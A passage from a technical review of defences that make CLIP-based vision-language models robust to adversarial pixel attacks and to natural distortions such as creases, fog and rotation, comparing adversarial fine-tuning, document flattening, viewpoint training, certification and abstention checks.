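| Standard CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
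| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

With FARE trained at 4/255, the model answers 30.5% of questions correctly under the 4/255 attack, about two fifths of its original clean score. OpenFlamingo recovers similarly, from 0 to 21%. FARE keeps more of the clean performance than TeCoA, and the two are about equal on attacked questions. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which extends this kind of training to CLIP's text encoder, also describes TeCoA as generalising poorly beyond its training data. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that TeCoA is stronger on ImageNet and FARE is stronger outside it, and proposes CARE, which combines them.

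The protection lowers scores even on images that nobody has attacked. FARE at 4/255 reduces VQAv2 performance by 6.2 points, or 8% of the score. On TextVQA, where the model has to read words in the picture, the score falls from 37.1 to 27.6, a loss of 26%. Reading small print depends on fine detail, so this loss matters for anyone who wants to use a robust encoder on creased documents.

Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. If a share p of images carries a 4/255 attack, the standard encoder and FARE answer equally many VQAv2 questions correctly when

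$$74.5(1-p) = 68.3(1-p) + 30.5p,$$

which gives p = 0.17. Below about one attacked image in six, the standard encoder gets more answers right overall. A bank might still prefer the robust one, because a single successful fraud can cost more than many ordinary mistakes.

In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) used a method that needs more compute. They took image encoders that other researchers had trained on attacked images from the start, first on web-scale data and then on ImageNet, and trained LLaVA's connector and language model to work with them. At 4/255, the version with the largest encoder, ViT-G, scored 76.6 on captions and 49.3% on VQAv2, compared with 35.1 and 28.9% for FARE in the same tests.

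Their encoder has about a billion parameters and FARE's has 304 million, so size, training data and the retrained language model could all have contributed. Malik and colleagues (2026) found that encoders with web-scale adversarial training kept more of their robustness when linked to CLIP's text encoder than encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet. This suggests that the amount and variety of data matter, but those encoders also differed in size.

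Malik and colleagues also gave LLaVA two encoders, the ViT-G and standard CLIP. Compared with the ViT-G alone, the pair raised the clean caption score from 110 to 126, but lowered the score under a simpler attack at 4/255 from 93 to 18, because the attacker could exploit the weaker encoder. Natural changes such as creases don't target the weaker encoder, so the pair might handle them well, but the corruption results don't include this combination.

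### Far outside the trained budget

Protection weakens quickly when an attack is stronger than those used in training, even if it is the same kind. FARE trained at 2/255 scores 53.6 on captions under a 2/255 attack and 31.0 under a 4/255 attack. In Malik and colleagues' tests, FARE trained at 4/255 falls from 35.1 under a 4/255 attack to 18.0 under an 8/255 attack.

Shading from the simulated wrinkles can darken a pixel by 20 times a budget of 4/255. Suppose a robust encoder's vector has length 10, and no change within 4/255 moves it by more than 1. Even if the encoder were equally stable at each of the 20 steps of 4/255, the vector could move by up to 20, twice its own length, so the bound would offer no protection.

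This calculation gives the worst case, however, and a wrinkle might move the vector much less than the bound allows. Someone designing a pixel attack searches for the most harmful direction available, but the direction of a wrinkle is unrelated to the model's weaknesses unless someone has searched for a harmful wrinkle.

Pixel-level defences may help somewhat against natural changes, because a model that has learned to ignore faint pixel patterns may have to rely on outlines and large shapes, which survive a gentle bend. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of a robust encoder's protection by moving its parts into standard CLIP one at a time. They tested the hybrids with AutoAttack at 4/255 on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs. Standard CLIP scored 0%. Replacing only the first layer, which turns patches into vectors, raised accuracy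 to 55.0%. Adding the attention part of the next block raised it to 80.7%, and the deeper layers added little.

The new first layer works as a low-pass filter. It strengthens smooth variation across a patch and weakens the rapid pixel-to-pixel variation that gives computed attacks much of their effect. The new attention part hardly responds to the picture. Nie and colleagues compared its output for a plain white image with that for 500 random images, and the average cosine similarity was 0.95, against 0.37 in standard CLIP. Its attention concentrates on blank, often white areas. They suggest that areas near the maximum value absorb small perturbations, although an attacker can still darken white pixels, since the cap of 255 only prevents brightening.

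These findings suggest that a robust encoder should handle changes to fine detail better than broad changes in light. Yin and colleagues reported a similar pattern in image classifiers in 2019. Adversarial training helped the classifiers with noise and other fine-grained corruptions but made them worse on fog and low contrast. The same year, Tramèr and Boneh proved for a simple statistical model that robustness to one type of perturbation can reduce robustness to another, and their examples included spatial changes.

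### When a smaller drop means a lower score

Corruption tests often report how much each model's score falls, which can be misleading when the models start from different scores. Take two invented encoders and their caption scores under mild and severe warping:

| Encoder | Mild warping | Severe warping | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 110 | 74 | 33% |
| Robust | 90 | 63 | 30% |

The robust encoder has the smaller drop, but its captions are worse at both strengths. Someone who reads only the last column would choose the wrong model for warped pictures.

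The measured drop also depends on the starting point. If an encoder scores 100 on clean photographs, 60 under mild fog and 45 under severe fog, severe fog has lowered its score by 55% from clean but only 25% from mild fog. A test that starts from the mild version leaves out any damage the mild version has already done.

Malik and colleagues measured their results this second way. They applied 15 standard corruptions at five strengths and divided the drop in score from strength 1 to strength 5 by the score at strength 1. They do not report the underlying scores. Sim-CLIP, listed in the table, is another fine-tuning method that needs no labels.

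| Corruption | Captions: CLIP | Captions: FARE | Captions: Sim-CLIP | Captions: ViT-G | Questions: CLIP | Questions: FARE | Questions: ViT-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 14% | 50% | 48% | 25% | 7% | 19% | 12% |
| Frost | 18% | 58% | 52% | 31% | 7% | 23% | 12% |
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 82% | 57% | 8% | 21% | 25% |
| Brightness | 4% | 20% | 16% | 7% | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 96% | 96% | 13% | 31% | 39% |
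| Defocus blur | 27% | 61% | 60% | 46% | 15% | 20% | 19% |
| Glass blur | 59% | 70% | 70% | 49% | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| Motion blur | 22% | 61% | 59% | 40% | 13% | 22% | 17% |
| Zoom blur | 34% | 59% | 56% | 45% | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Elastic warping | 34% | 33% | 31% | 25% | 15% | 16% | 11% |
| Pixelation | 8% | 14% | 13% | 9% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 7% | 2% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
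| Gaussian noise | 34% | 56% | 49% | 28% | 19% | 24% | 13% |
| Shot noise | 28% | 53% | 50% | 28% | 18% | 24% | 8% |
| Impulse noise | 29% | 53% | 47% | 26% | 16% | 22% | 9% |

The captioning scores of FARE and Sim-CLIP drop more than those of standard CLIP on 13 of the 15 corruptions, often at least twice as much. The exceptions are JPEG compression and elastic warping. Malik and colleagues' own ViT-G drops less than CLIP on five corruptions, so their statement that standard CLIP performs best on every corruption may be true of the scores but isn't true of the drops.

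FARE scored 117.3 on clean photographs, so an 84% drop from mild to thick fog leaves it with at most 18, unless mild fog improves its captions. It scored 35 under the 4/255 attack it was trained to resist, so thick fog does more damage than that attack. By the same reasoning, severe loss of contrast leaves it with at most 7.

The training may explain these losses. If low contrast reduces brightness differences to a tenth, an object that differed from its background by 40/255 now differs by 4/255. The encoder was trained to ignore changes of up to 4/255, so it may also ignore the object. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the losses under fog, which also lowers contrast, and the equally poor low-contrast results of ViT-G, which was trained at the same budget.

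The low-pass account fits the results less well. It predicts the good results for JPEG compression, which mostly disturbs fine detail, and the bad results for fog. On this account, blur should also do little harm, because it removes fine detail that a robust encoder does not use, but FARE's drop under defocus blur is more than twice CLIP's. Noise also hurts FARE more than CLIP, unlike in the earlier classifier research. The strongest noise is probably far larger than the perturbations used in training, but that alone would not make FARE worse than an encoder with no such training.

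ViT-G does better than FARE on every corruption in the captions test except low contrast. This is the best evidence that some robust encoders can handle natural changes reasonably well. However, a standard encoder of ViT-G's size, trained on the same data without attacks and built into LLaVA in the same way, might do better still, and that control is missing.

### What the warping result is worth

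Elastic warping, the corruption most like a simulated wrinkle, gives one of the more favourable comparisons for the fine-tuned encoders. FARE's caption score drops by 32.6% and standard CLIP's by 33.6%, but FARE starts lower. If strength 1 lowers neither model's score, CLIP ends at 126.5 × 0.664 = 84 and FARE at 117.3 × 0.674 = 79. FARE would have to drop by less than about 28% to beat CLIP. ViT-G drops by only 25% but would still end slightly behind CLIP, at 82.

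If mild warping hurts one encoder more than the other, their order could change, but checking this would require the missing scores. In question answering, FARE drops slightly more than CLIP on VQAv2 (16% against 15%) but less on OK-VQA (13% against 18%). If these tests used 500 questions each, as the attack tests did, the sampling error of each drop would be up to about four points on VQAv2, so neither gap is strong evidence.

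Adversarial fine-tuning seems to have little effect on robustness to warping once the encoder's lower starting score is taken into account. The robust model still produces worse captions for both flat and warped pictures.

Several captions of wrinkled photographs mentioned objects that weren't there. FARE and Sim-CLIP also have a lower starting point on this problem, since they make more mistakes about which objects are present even in unwrinkled photographs. In the POPE test, models are asked whether particular objects are in an ordinary photograph, and they score higher when they make fewer false claims and miss fewer objects. Standard CLIP scored 86, ViT-G 83, FARE 78 and Sim-CLIP 74.

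### Hard photographs, written labels and stickers

Jia and colleagues also found that robust CLIP models were less accurate than standard CLIP on unaltered photographs. The robust models averaged 34.2% accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, and 31.6% on RTA-100, where objects carry misleading written labels. The paper gives exact figures only for the robust models and shows standard CLIP's results in a chart. Jia and colleagues describe the two groups as comparable on ordinary ImageNet, so a general failure to recognise ImageNet's classes doesn't explain the gap on ImageNet-A.

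The mix of models might explain why the robust ones scored lower. Jia and colleagues compared three standard CLIP models with six robust ones, four trained with FARE and two with TeCoA, but did not give each model's size in the text. Suppose that large encoders score 50% and small ones 30%, with or without a defence. A standard group with two large models and one small one would average 43%, and a robust group with two large and four small ones would average 37%. The robust models would look six or seven points worse even though the defence had no effect. Comparing each robust encoder with the exact CLIP model it came from would avoid this problem.

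Robust encoders do badly on photographs with misleading written labels, which is surprising because they read text less well and so should be misled less. This may be because they recognise the objects themselves less well, since FARE and TeCoA were trained on ImageNet and RTA-100 covers a different set of objects. Testing them on photographs of the same objects without the labels would separate the effect of poor recognition from the effect of the words. The attention-based defence TGA-ZSR also lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A, which makes it less likely that the loss on that dataset comes only from the choice of models.

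Nie and colleagues offer an explanation for such losses. When they moved the deeper layers of FARE's encoder into standard CLIP, accuracy fell on both clean and attacked images from a flower dataset not used in fine-tuning. They conclude that the deeper layers had overfitted to ImageNet. If so, part of the loss comes from fine-tuning on a narrow set of images rather than from robustness itself, and a defence confined to the first layers might avoid it.

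Other kinds of attack also work against these encoders. Huang and colleagues tested FARE and TeCoA, both trained at 2/255, against three patterns an attacker can add to any image. The table shows the average share of labelling accuracy each pattern removed across eight datasets.

| Pattern | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|
| Capped in the L-infinity norm, 12/255 | 13% | 7% |
| Penalised in the L2 norm, no cap | 58% | 27% |
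| Patch, like a sticker on the picture | 96% | 96% |

The first row shows that the training protected the encoders, since the strongest version of the same attack removed 76% of accuracy from undefended ones. The training gave no protection against the patch.

The patch result is weaker evidence against pixel-level defences than it looks, because the method penalises large patches but doesn't limit their size. When Huang and colleagues went from 32 source encoders to 64, the attack's success rate on undefended encoders rose from 56% to 96%, but they also halved the size penalty. The later patch may simply cover more of the picture, and people might fail on it too.

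The L2 pattern has no cap either, which matters because a capped one is much less effective. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, attacked robust encoders within an L2 budget of 3. On a task where standard CLIP fell to zero, FARE's encoder kept 52% accuracy and TeCoA's 72%. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 4/255 has an L2 norm of

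$$\frac{4}{255}\sqrt{3\times 224\times 224} = 6.1,$$

so a budget of 3 is about half the length of the longest change in the training. L-infinity training therefore does carry over to another norm when the changes stay about as small as those in training. The uncapped patterns suggest that this stops when the changes grow, and natural changes are usually large.

### Evidence that robust encoders see more as people do

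In the most encouraging result for robust encoders, Croce and colleagues also found that these encoders match human judgements of image similarity better than standard ones. The encoder is given a reference picture and two others, and has to pick the one that people consider more similar to the reference. Guessing gives 50%. On NIGHTS, a dataset of synthetic images, standard CLIP ViT-L/14 agreed with people 81.7% of the time, FARE's version 87.2% and TeCoA's 89.1%. FARE therefore removed about 30% of the disagreements. The gains appeared with every type of encoder tested and on a second dataset, BAPPS, which consists of small distorted image patches.

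This supports the idea that training on attacked images makes an encoder less dependent on details that people don't notice. The pictures in NIGHTS differ in pose, perspective, colour, shape and number of objects, so the gain extends beyond pixel noise.

But an encoder can agree with people about similarity without being stable. If people judge a picture of a chair less similar once the chair has turned, an encoder scores better when its vector changes with the turn, whereas a model that has to name the chair from any angle needs the vector to stay the same. An encoder can also judge overall resemblance well while losing details that a question asks about, such as small print or a third animal. Croce and colleagues did not test captions or answers, so their result doesn't contradict the losses in Malik and colleagues' tests.

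### Cleaning the image at test time

Other defences leave the encoder's training alone and act when an image arrives. The simplest way to purify an image is to blur it slightly. Suppose an attack adds +4, −4, +4 to three neighbouring pixels, and the blur replaces each pixel by a quarter of its left neighbour, half of itself and a quarter of its right neighbour. The middle pixel's change becomes

$$\tfrac14(+4) + \tfrac12(-4) + \tfrac14(+4) = 0,$$

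and the attack disappears. If a shadow darkens all three pixels by 80, the same blur gives −20 − 40 − 20 = −80, so the shadow stays exactly as it was. Blurring doesn't move a displaced edge back either.

More elaborate methods, such as TTC, CLIPure and R-TPT, use a generative model to redraw the image without the perturbation, or adjust the image's vector or the text prompt for each picture. Nie and colleagues note that these methods are slow because they work on each image separately. Their own method, R-Adapt, blurs the image and replaces the first attention output with a fixed one, imitating what they found in robust encoders. The simplest version needs no training and gets the fixed output by showing standard CLIP a plain white picture. A version tuned on 2,000 attacked images beat FARE by an average of 10.8% on clean images and 4.4% on attacked ones across 16 classification tests.

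R-Adapt avoids much of the accuracy loss on clean images, which would also help with natural changes. But its protection against pixel attacks comes from filters that target faint, rapid variation. Nothing in the design corrects a bend, and the filters' blur could make small text on a creased page even harder to read.

Malik and colleagues tried changing the prompt instead. Telling the model that the image might be adversarially perturbed raised FARE's caption score under the 4/255 attack from 35 to 41. Adding an irrelevant sentence about clouds drifting over a city raised it to 47, so the gain evidently didn't depend on the model understanding the warning. The new wording probably helped because the attacker had computed the perturbation for the original prompt, in which case an attacker who knew the new prompt could allow for it. A wrinkle isn't tuned to a prompt, so changing the prompt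 would not reduce its effect in this way.

### What this implies for wrinkles

A short search found no tests of these defences on simulated wrinkles, relit photographs or turned objects. The conclusions about wrinkles are therefore inferred from results on warping, fog and contrast, and they differ for the two parts of the wrinkle attack.

Results for elastic warping suggest that bending would cut a fine-tuned encoder's score by about the same share as standard CLIP's, from a lower starting point. Shading looks more harmful, though less so than the figures for fog suggest. The wrinkle formula multiplies brightness by at least 0.4, so a difference of 40/255 between an object and its background shrinks at worst to 16/255, still four times the budget used in training. Shading could also interfere with the white areas that FARE's early attention relies on, because at medium settings no pixel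 stays brighter than 230.

None of the corruption tests involved a search, so they don't measure how much extra damage a search does. Robust encoders might reduce that extra damage. If training on attacked images makes the model's scores change more smoothly as an image changes, there may be fewer isolated settings where a small adjustment to the wrinkle causes a sudden error.

The test would be easy to run, because FARE's encoder fits into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining and its weights are public. It needs four encoders: standard CLIP, FARE at 2/255, FARE at 4/255, and a copy of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet for the same number of steps with FARE's loss but without attacks. Including the copy would show whether any drop in performance comes from the extra training or from the attacked images. The test should use the same random wrinkles for every encoder and also run a new search for harmful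 wrinkles against each one.

The tester should report the actual scores, including those on clean photographs. If robust training removes reliance on fragile texture, FARE's score should fall clearly less than those of standard CLIP and the unattacked copy when the picture is only bent. FARE would be worth using on wrinkled pictures only if its score on them were also higher.

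## Choosing defences made for natural changes

The easiest defence is to repair the photograph before it reaches the model, which itself stays unchanged. If that isn't enough, a developer can retrain the model on natural changes or seek a mathematical guarantee that covers a range of them. A system can also decline to answer when its answer changes too easily.

### Flattening creased documents

A flattening tool estimates how a page bends and reverses the distortion. *TeleOCR* (2026) describes one such tool, DDCP, which finds a fixed number of control points on the photographed page and matches them to points on a flat reference page. From these pairs, DDCP calculates a displacement field that is the reverse of the kind used to simulate a wrinkle. *TeleOCR* builds flattening into the vision-language model itself, so no separate tool has to run first.

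Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DocPTBench*, measured how much flattening helps. They made photographed versions of 981 digital documents and ran them all through a commercial flattening service. The models wrote out each page's contents. The score is an edit distance, roughly the percentage of the output that someone would have to correct, averaged over text, formulas, tables and reading order. The last two columns give the share of the added error that flattening removed.

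| Model | Original, English | Photographed, English | Flattened, English | Removed, English | Removed, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL | 10.5 | 37.5 | 15.9 | 80% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 13.4 | 54.4 | 22.1 | 79% | 61% |
| olmOCR2 | 16.1 | 27.8 | 17.5 | 88% | 41% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 16.6 | 27.7 | 19.0 | 78% | 62% |
| GLM-4.5v | 25.5 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 114% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.8 | 18.2 | 16.9 | 38% | 34% |

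Flattening gives a large gain for little effort, and it can matter more than the choice of model. PaddleOCR-VL, a specialised document reader, made about twice as many errors as Gemini 2.5 Pro on photographed English pages. With flattening, it made fewer errors than Gemini, whether or not Gemini's pages were flattened too. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may need flattening less.

Flattening doesn't restore the original quality. PaddleOCR-VL's error on plain text was 4.1 on the originals, 29.5 on the photographs and 10.0 after flattening, so a flattened receipt would still have more than twice as many wrong characters as a clean one. Du and colleagues blame the remaining errors on uneven light and blur, which flattening doesn't remove. Resampling may add to them. Suppose a black line one pixel wide lies on white paper. A simulated wrinkle moves it by half a pixel, which spreads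 it over two grey pixels. Moving it back puts it in the right place but spreads it over three pixels, the darkest of which is only half as dark as the original line. Flattening also can't recover text hidden inside a fold.

The test provides limited evidence about creases for three reasons. Computer simulation produced 981 of the 1,381 "photographed" images, and the main results don't separate them from the 400 real photographs. The web address of the flattening service also contains the words "crop enhance image", so the service may improve contrast as well as geometry. That would explain why GLM-4.5v read flattened pages better than the originals. Finally, the test doesn't run flat originals through the service, so it can't show whether the service damages pages that need no repair.

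Whether to flatten every page depends on the size of such damage. If the service raised the error on flat pages by 2 points, flattening every English page would lower PaddleOCR-VL's overall error only if more than 8% of pages were photographs like these, on which flattening cuts the error by 21.6 points. For Gemini, where the cut is 1.3 points, the share would have to exceed 61%.

### Correcting light or taking another photograph

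Shading multiplies each pixel's brightness by some factor, so dividing by that factor removes the shading. If a shadow darkens a pixel from 200 to 120, the factor is 0.6, and dividing 120 by 0.6 restores the original 200. On a document, nearby blank paper gives a good estimate of the factor because the paper should be equally white everywhere. An ordinary scene has no such reference, so a tool may treat a black cat as a shadow and turn it grey.

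Some information is also lost for good. At the darkest simulated shading, a factor of 0.4, pixel values of 50 and 51 are both stored as 20, and no correction can separate them. Glare is worse because it can turn both print and paper pure white. Du and colleagues did not test light correction on its own, so their results don't show how much it would add to flattening.

A second photograph can recover information lost in the first. In the pose tests in *Advdreamer Unveils*, moving slightly away from the worst pose often restored the right label but hardly helped GPT-4o answer questions. Moving the camera also doesn't remove a crease, so users should be told to smooth the page or change the light.

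One way to measure this is with *MDPBench* (2026), a collection of photographed documents in many languages. It has three photographs of each document, two taken indoors and one outdoors, with the printed pages bent or wrinkled. A tester could compare a model's score when given one photograph with its score when given two, and check how often both photographs lead to the same error.

### Training on the changes

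A developer can build the protection into the model by retraining it on images that are bent, relit or resampled, while keeping the correct captions and answers. This works only if the answer is still correct and visible in the altered image. Mirroring an image changes the answers to questions about left and right, and training on an unreadable page teaches a model to invent text. *WeVisDoc* (2026) therefore describes checking each degraded page against its target text before using it for training.

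Saxena and colleagues call for training on geometric changes and resampling, the weak points in their tests. *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026) attributes a document model's precision in poor contrast to training on varied lighting. But more training images might not fix the failures that Fan and colleagues found in 2025, when they studied changes in an object's position, size, orientation and surroundings. They traced those failures largely to how the models are built.

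The most detailed evidence concerns viewpoint. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Omniview-Tuning*, collected 4.6 million captioned images of roughly 100,000 objects, each from many angles. They rendered some from 3D models and took the rest from videos of real objects. The captions came from InstructBLIP, which also misnames objects at odd angles, so the researchers told it what each object was. They then trained CLIP's image encoder to minimise

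$$L = L_{ITC} + \lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\in O_i}\max\left(d(z_{ij},c_i)+m,\,0\right).$$

The first term is CLIP's usual loss for matching images with captions. In the second, z_ij is the vector for view j of object i, c_i is a weighted centre of all the object's views, d is the cosine distance and m is a small margin. O_i contains only the five views farthest from the centre, so training works mainly on the worst views, which saves computing and disturbs the encoder less. Training also updates only a small add-on, with 6.6 million weights in a model of 151 million.

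Ruan and colleagues retrained six CLIP models. The table shows labelling accuracy for the two that had the lowest and highest scores on unusual viewpoints before retraining.

| Test images | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, before | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, after | MetaCLIP ViT-L/14, before | MetaCLIP ViT-L/14, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 66.5 | 67.8 | 79.1 | 77.7 |
| CIFAR-100, tiny photographs | 75.8 | 65.0 | 84.1 | 84.0 |
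| Sketches | 53.6 | 45.8 | 68.9 | 64.4 |
| Art and other renditions | 61.0 | 50.3 | 81.8 | 77.0 |
| ImageNet-V+, unusual viewpoints | 37.1 | 59.5 | 66.4 | 75.4 |
| OOD-CV, unusual poses | 46.9 | 52.8 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| MIRO, many viewpoints | 33.0 | 35.4 | 48.1 | 46.4 |

Both models gained a lot on ImageNet-V+, but that test set comes from the same earlier project as IM3D, which supplied some of the training images. On OOD-CV and MIRO, the smaller model gained 2 to 6 points and the larger one lost almost 2. The larger model, which was the best before this training, therefore gained little except on the test set most closely related to the training images.

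Training on viewpoint changes also hurt performance on other kinds of change. The smaller model lost 8 points on sketches and 11 on renditions. The average loss that Ruan and colleagues report on such images is only 2.6 points, because a gain of 8 points on another test set offsets much of the losses. Their tests didn't include wrinkles or relit photographs, so they can't show whether training on viewpoints helps with those changes.

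Captions are the harder test. Ruan and colleagues put four versions of OpenAI's CLIP into LLaVA with 7 billion parameters and counted a caption as correct if it was similar enough to the object's name. These are the percentages at the middle of their three thresholds:

| Encoder | Ordinary photographs | Photographs, unusual poses | IM3D renderings | ImageNet-V+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 61.1 | 53.6 | 53.3 | 25.5 |
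| Omniview-Tuning | 59.5 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 58.9 | 45.9 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 58.9 | 41.6 | 30.1 | 11.6 |

On photographs of objects in unusual poses, viewpoint training made no difference. It also made no difference for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, which scored 58.6 with either encoder. The table also gives direct evidence against using robust encoders for turned objects. They score only two points below standard CLIP on ordinary photographs, but their scores fall much further when the pose is unusual.

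Examples found by search might make training more effective, as they do against pixel attacks, but finding them can take a lot of computing time. One pass of the pose search over 10,000 photographs would take about 2,800 hours on one graphics card, and the search has to run again as the model changes. Searching for wrinkles is much faster, since each try needs only some resampling and one run of CLIP. For lighting, following gradients through the relighting model, as Yang and colleagues did with LightD, might shorten the search. Neither Liu and colleagues' lighting study nor the main experiments in *Advdreamer Unveils* test retraining on the images they found.

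### Guarantees over a range of changes

Testing can find failures but can't prove that none exist. Certification is an attempt to prove that a model's label for an image stays the same throughout a stated range of changes. For pixel attacks, the range is a limit on how much each pixel can change, such as 4/255. For natural changes, it can be every rotation up to 10 degrees, for example.

Randomised smoothing is one way to get such a guarantee. Instead of using the model's answer to a single image, the system makes many randomly changed copies and takes the most common label. DeformRS, a 2021 method by Alfarra and colleagues, applies this to deformations by randomising the movement of the pixels instead of their values. If the random settings follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the top label appears with probability at least p, the label stays the same for any further change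 up to

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ is 5 degrees of rotation and the model labels all 1,000 copies of a photographed form "invoice". A slightly unstable model could do this by chance, so p may be below 1, but it is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46, so the certified range is 12.3 degrees in either direction. Even a perfectly stable model could not get a larger certified range from 1,000 copies at this σ and confidence level.

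The guarantee covers the vote, not the model's answer to one image, and each vote takes 1,000 runs. A strict guarantee must also account for the slight blur from rotating an already rotated image.

The guarantee depends heavily on which settings are randomised. The same calculation can randomise the displacement of every pixel separately, with σ at 5 pixels. R is then 12.3 pixels, but it limits the L2 norm of all the displacements together. Shifting a 336 by 336 image sideways moves 112,896 pixels, so a shift of one pixel has a norm of 336. The guarantee would therefore only cover shifts of up to 12.3/336, or about 0.04 pixels. Describing the shift with a single number avoids this problem.

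Simulated wrinkles fall in between, with 17 settings and 24 to 36 ripple-centre coordinates. If all of these change by the same number of standard deviations, each can move by less than 0.4σ within R = 2.46σ.

### Using words to define the change

Some changes have no convenient formula. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, describe them with a pair of prompts, such as "a photo of a receipt" and "a photo of a crumpled receipt". CLIP turns each prompt into a vector, and the two vectors define a plane. The method rotates the part of the image's vector that lies in this plane and keeps the rest fixed. The lead of one label over another then has the form

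$$m(\varphi) = A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C,$$

where φ is the angle of rotation. Solving m = 0 for every pair of labels gives the exact angles at which the winning label can change, with no random sampling.

An invented example with three-number vectors shows how this works. The photograph is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the plain prompt is (1, 0, 0) and the crumpled prompt is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The two candidate labels are "receipt", which uses the plain prompt, and "napkin", at (0.6, 0.8, 0). After rotation, the image's vector is (0.6 cos φ, 0.6 sin φ, 0.8), and the lead of "receipt" is

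$$0.6\cos\varphi - (0.36\cos\varphi + 0.48\sin\varphi) = 0.24\cos\varphi - 0.48\sin\varphi.$$

This reaches zero at φ = 26.6 degrees, where tan φ = 0.5. The crumpled prompt lies at 36.9 degrees, so the label is certified for the first 72% of the way from "receipt" to "crumpled receipt" and then changes to "napkin".

The proof covers points on this path, but the vector of a real crumpled receipt may lie off it. To allow for that, the researchers set a limit δ on the distance between matching image and text vectors. They certify a label only where its lead exceeds δ times the distance between the two labels' vectors. In the example, the labels' vectors are 0.89 apart, and a δ of 0.1 reduces the certified range from 26.6 to 17.0 degrees.

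With CLIP, no label would pass at a realistic δ. A label's lead can never exceed the distance between the two labels' vectors, so no label can pass once δ reaches 1. The cosine between a CLIP image vector and the vector of its matching caption is typically about 0.3, which puts them √(2 − 2 × 0.3) = 1.18 apart. The researchers acknowledge that the bound can become too cautious when images and text lie far apart, and they chose the values of δ they tested instead of measuring the gap.

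They also compared the certified share of each path with that of a path fitted to real images. For changes of viewpoint in aircraft photographs, the two shares differed by an average of 27 percentage points. The certified share is useful for finding out which descriptions a classifier is sensitive to, but it is far from a guarantee about photographs.

Neither approach covers free-form captions. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels with boundaries between them, whereas a caption can be correct in many different wordings, and each word depends on the words before it. Smoothing can still certify a yes-or-no fact about the caption, such as whether it mentions a bus. At one second per caption, captioning 1,000 randomly altered copies of a photograph would take about 17 minutes, and the guarantee would not cover other errors in the same sentence, such as mentioning an apple that isn't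 there.

### Declining to answer

A check that needs far fewer resources is to make a few mild versions of each image, for instance by shifting it two pixels or resizing it slightly, and send the case to a person if the model's answers differ. Some evidence supports this. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that models were far more likely to be right about an image when their answers stayed stable.

The check requires extra computing and also rejects some correct answers. If a system using Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed full agreement across Rosenfeld and colleagues' 27 versions, it would decline to answer for more than a third of the NaturalBench images. With fewer versions or a majority rule, it would decline less often but miss more errors.

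A check that makes a model decline some questions is useful if the declined answers are mostly wrong. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the check declines 10 of its right answers and 12 of its wrong ones. The model then gets 70 of the remaining 78 right, or about 90%. Declining 22 questions at random would leave accuracy at 80%. A tester should always report the number of questions answered along with the accuracy, since a system can look accurate by answering almost nothing.

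The check works best when a failure depends on an exact alignment of pixels. A deep crease is still there after a two-pixel shift, so the model may give the same wrong answer every time. An attacker can also search for wrinkles that produce stable errors. With captions, the system also has to recognise that "a man with a dog" and "a dog beside a man" agree.

### The test a defence should pass

Testers should first try a defence on changes that were not used to build it. Saxena and colleagues' 49 distortions are convenient for this, but the tester should hold out whole categories, because distortions within a category can be alike. For a model trained on elastic warping, a perspective change would be close to the training distortions, whereas blur or a colour shift would be new.

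Tests of a defence should include real photographs, but the document collections overlap. *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training* (2026) introduces Wild-OmniDocBench, which contains photographs of OmniDocBench pages that were printed and bent. DocPTBench uses pages from the same source, so a developer who tunes a defence on one and tests it on the other would be testing on text already used for tuning.

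The second requirement is a new search against the complete defended system, because images found against the undefended model target only that model's weak points. If the system flattens pages and compares five versions of each image, every candidate wrinkle has to go through both steps before it is scored. With 300 photographs and 350 tries each, this means 525,000 model runs instead of 105,000. The pose search would take about 84 hours on one graphics card for 300 photographs, even without the extra runs.

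Third, the defence must not lose too much accuracy on unaltered images, including kinds that weren't in its training data. Nie and colleagues list lost accuracy and overfitting among the usual drawbacks of adversarial fine-tuning, and the sketch results show that viewpoint training has them too. Small losses take many questions to detect. If a defence changes 2% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, the tester needs about 1,500 questions to measure the net change in accuracy to within one percentage point. The tester should set the limit on acceptable losses before the test, separately for each kind of image, so that a gain on one can't hide a loss on another.
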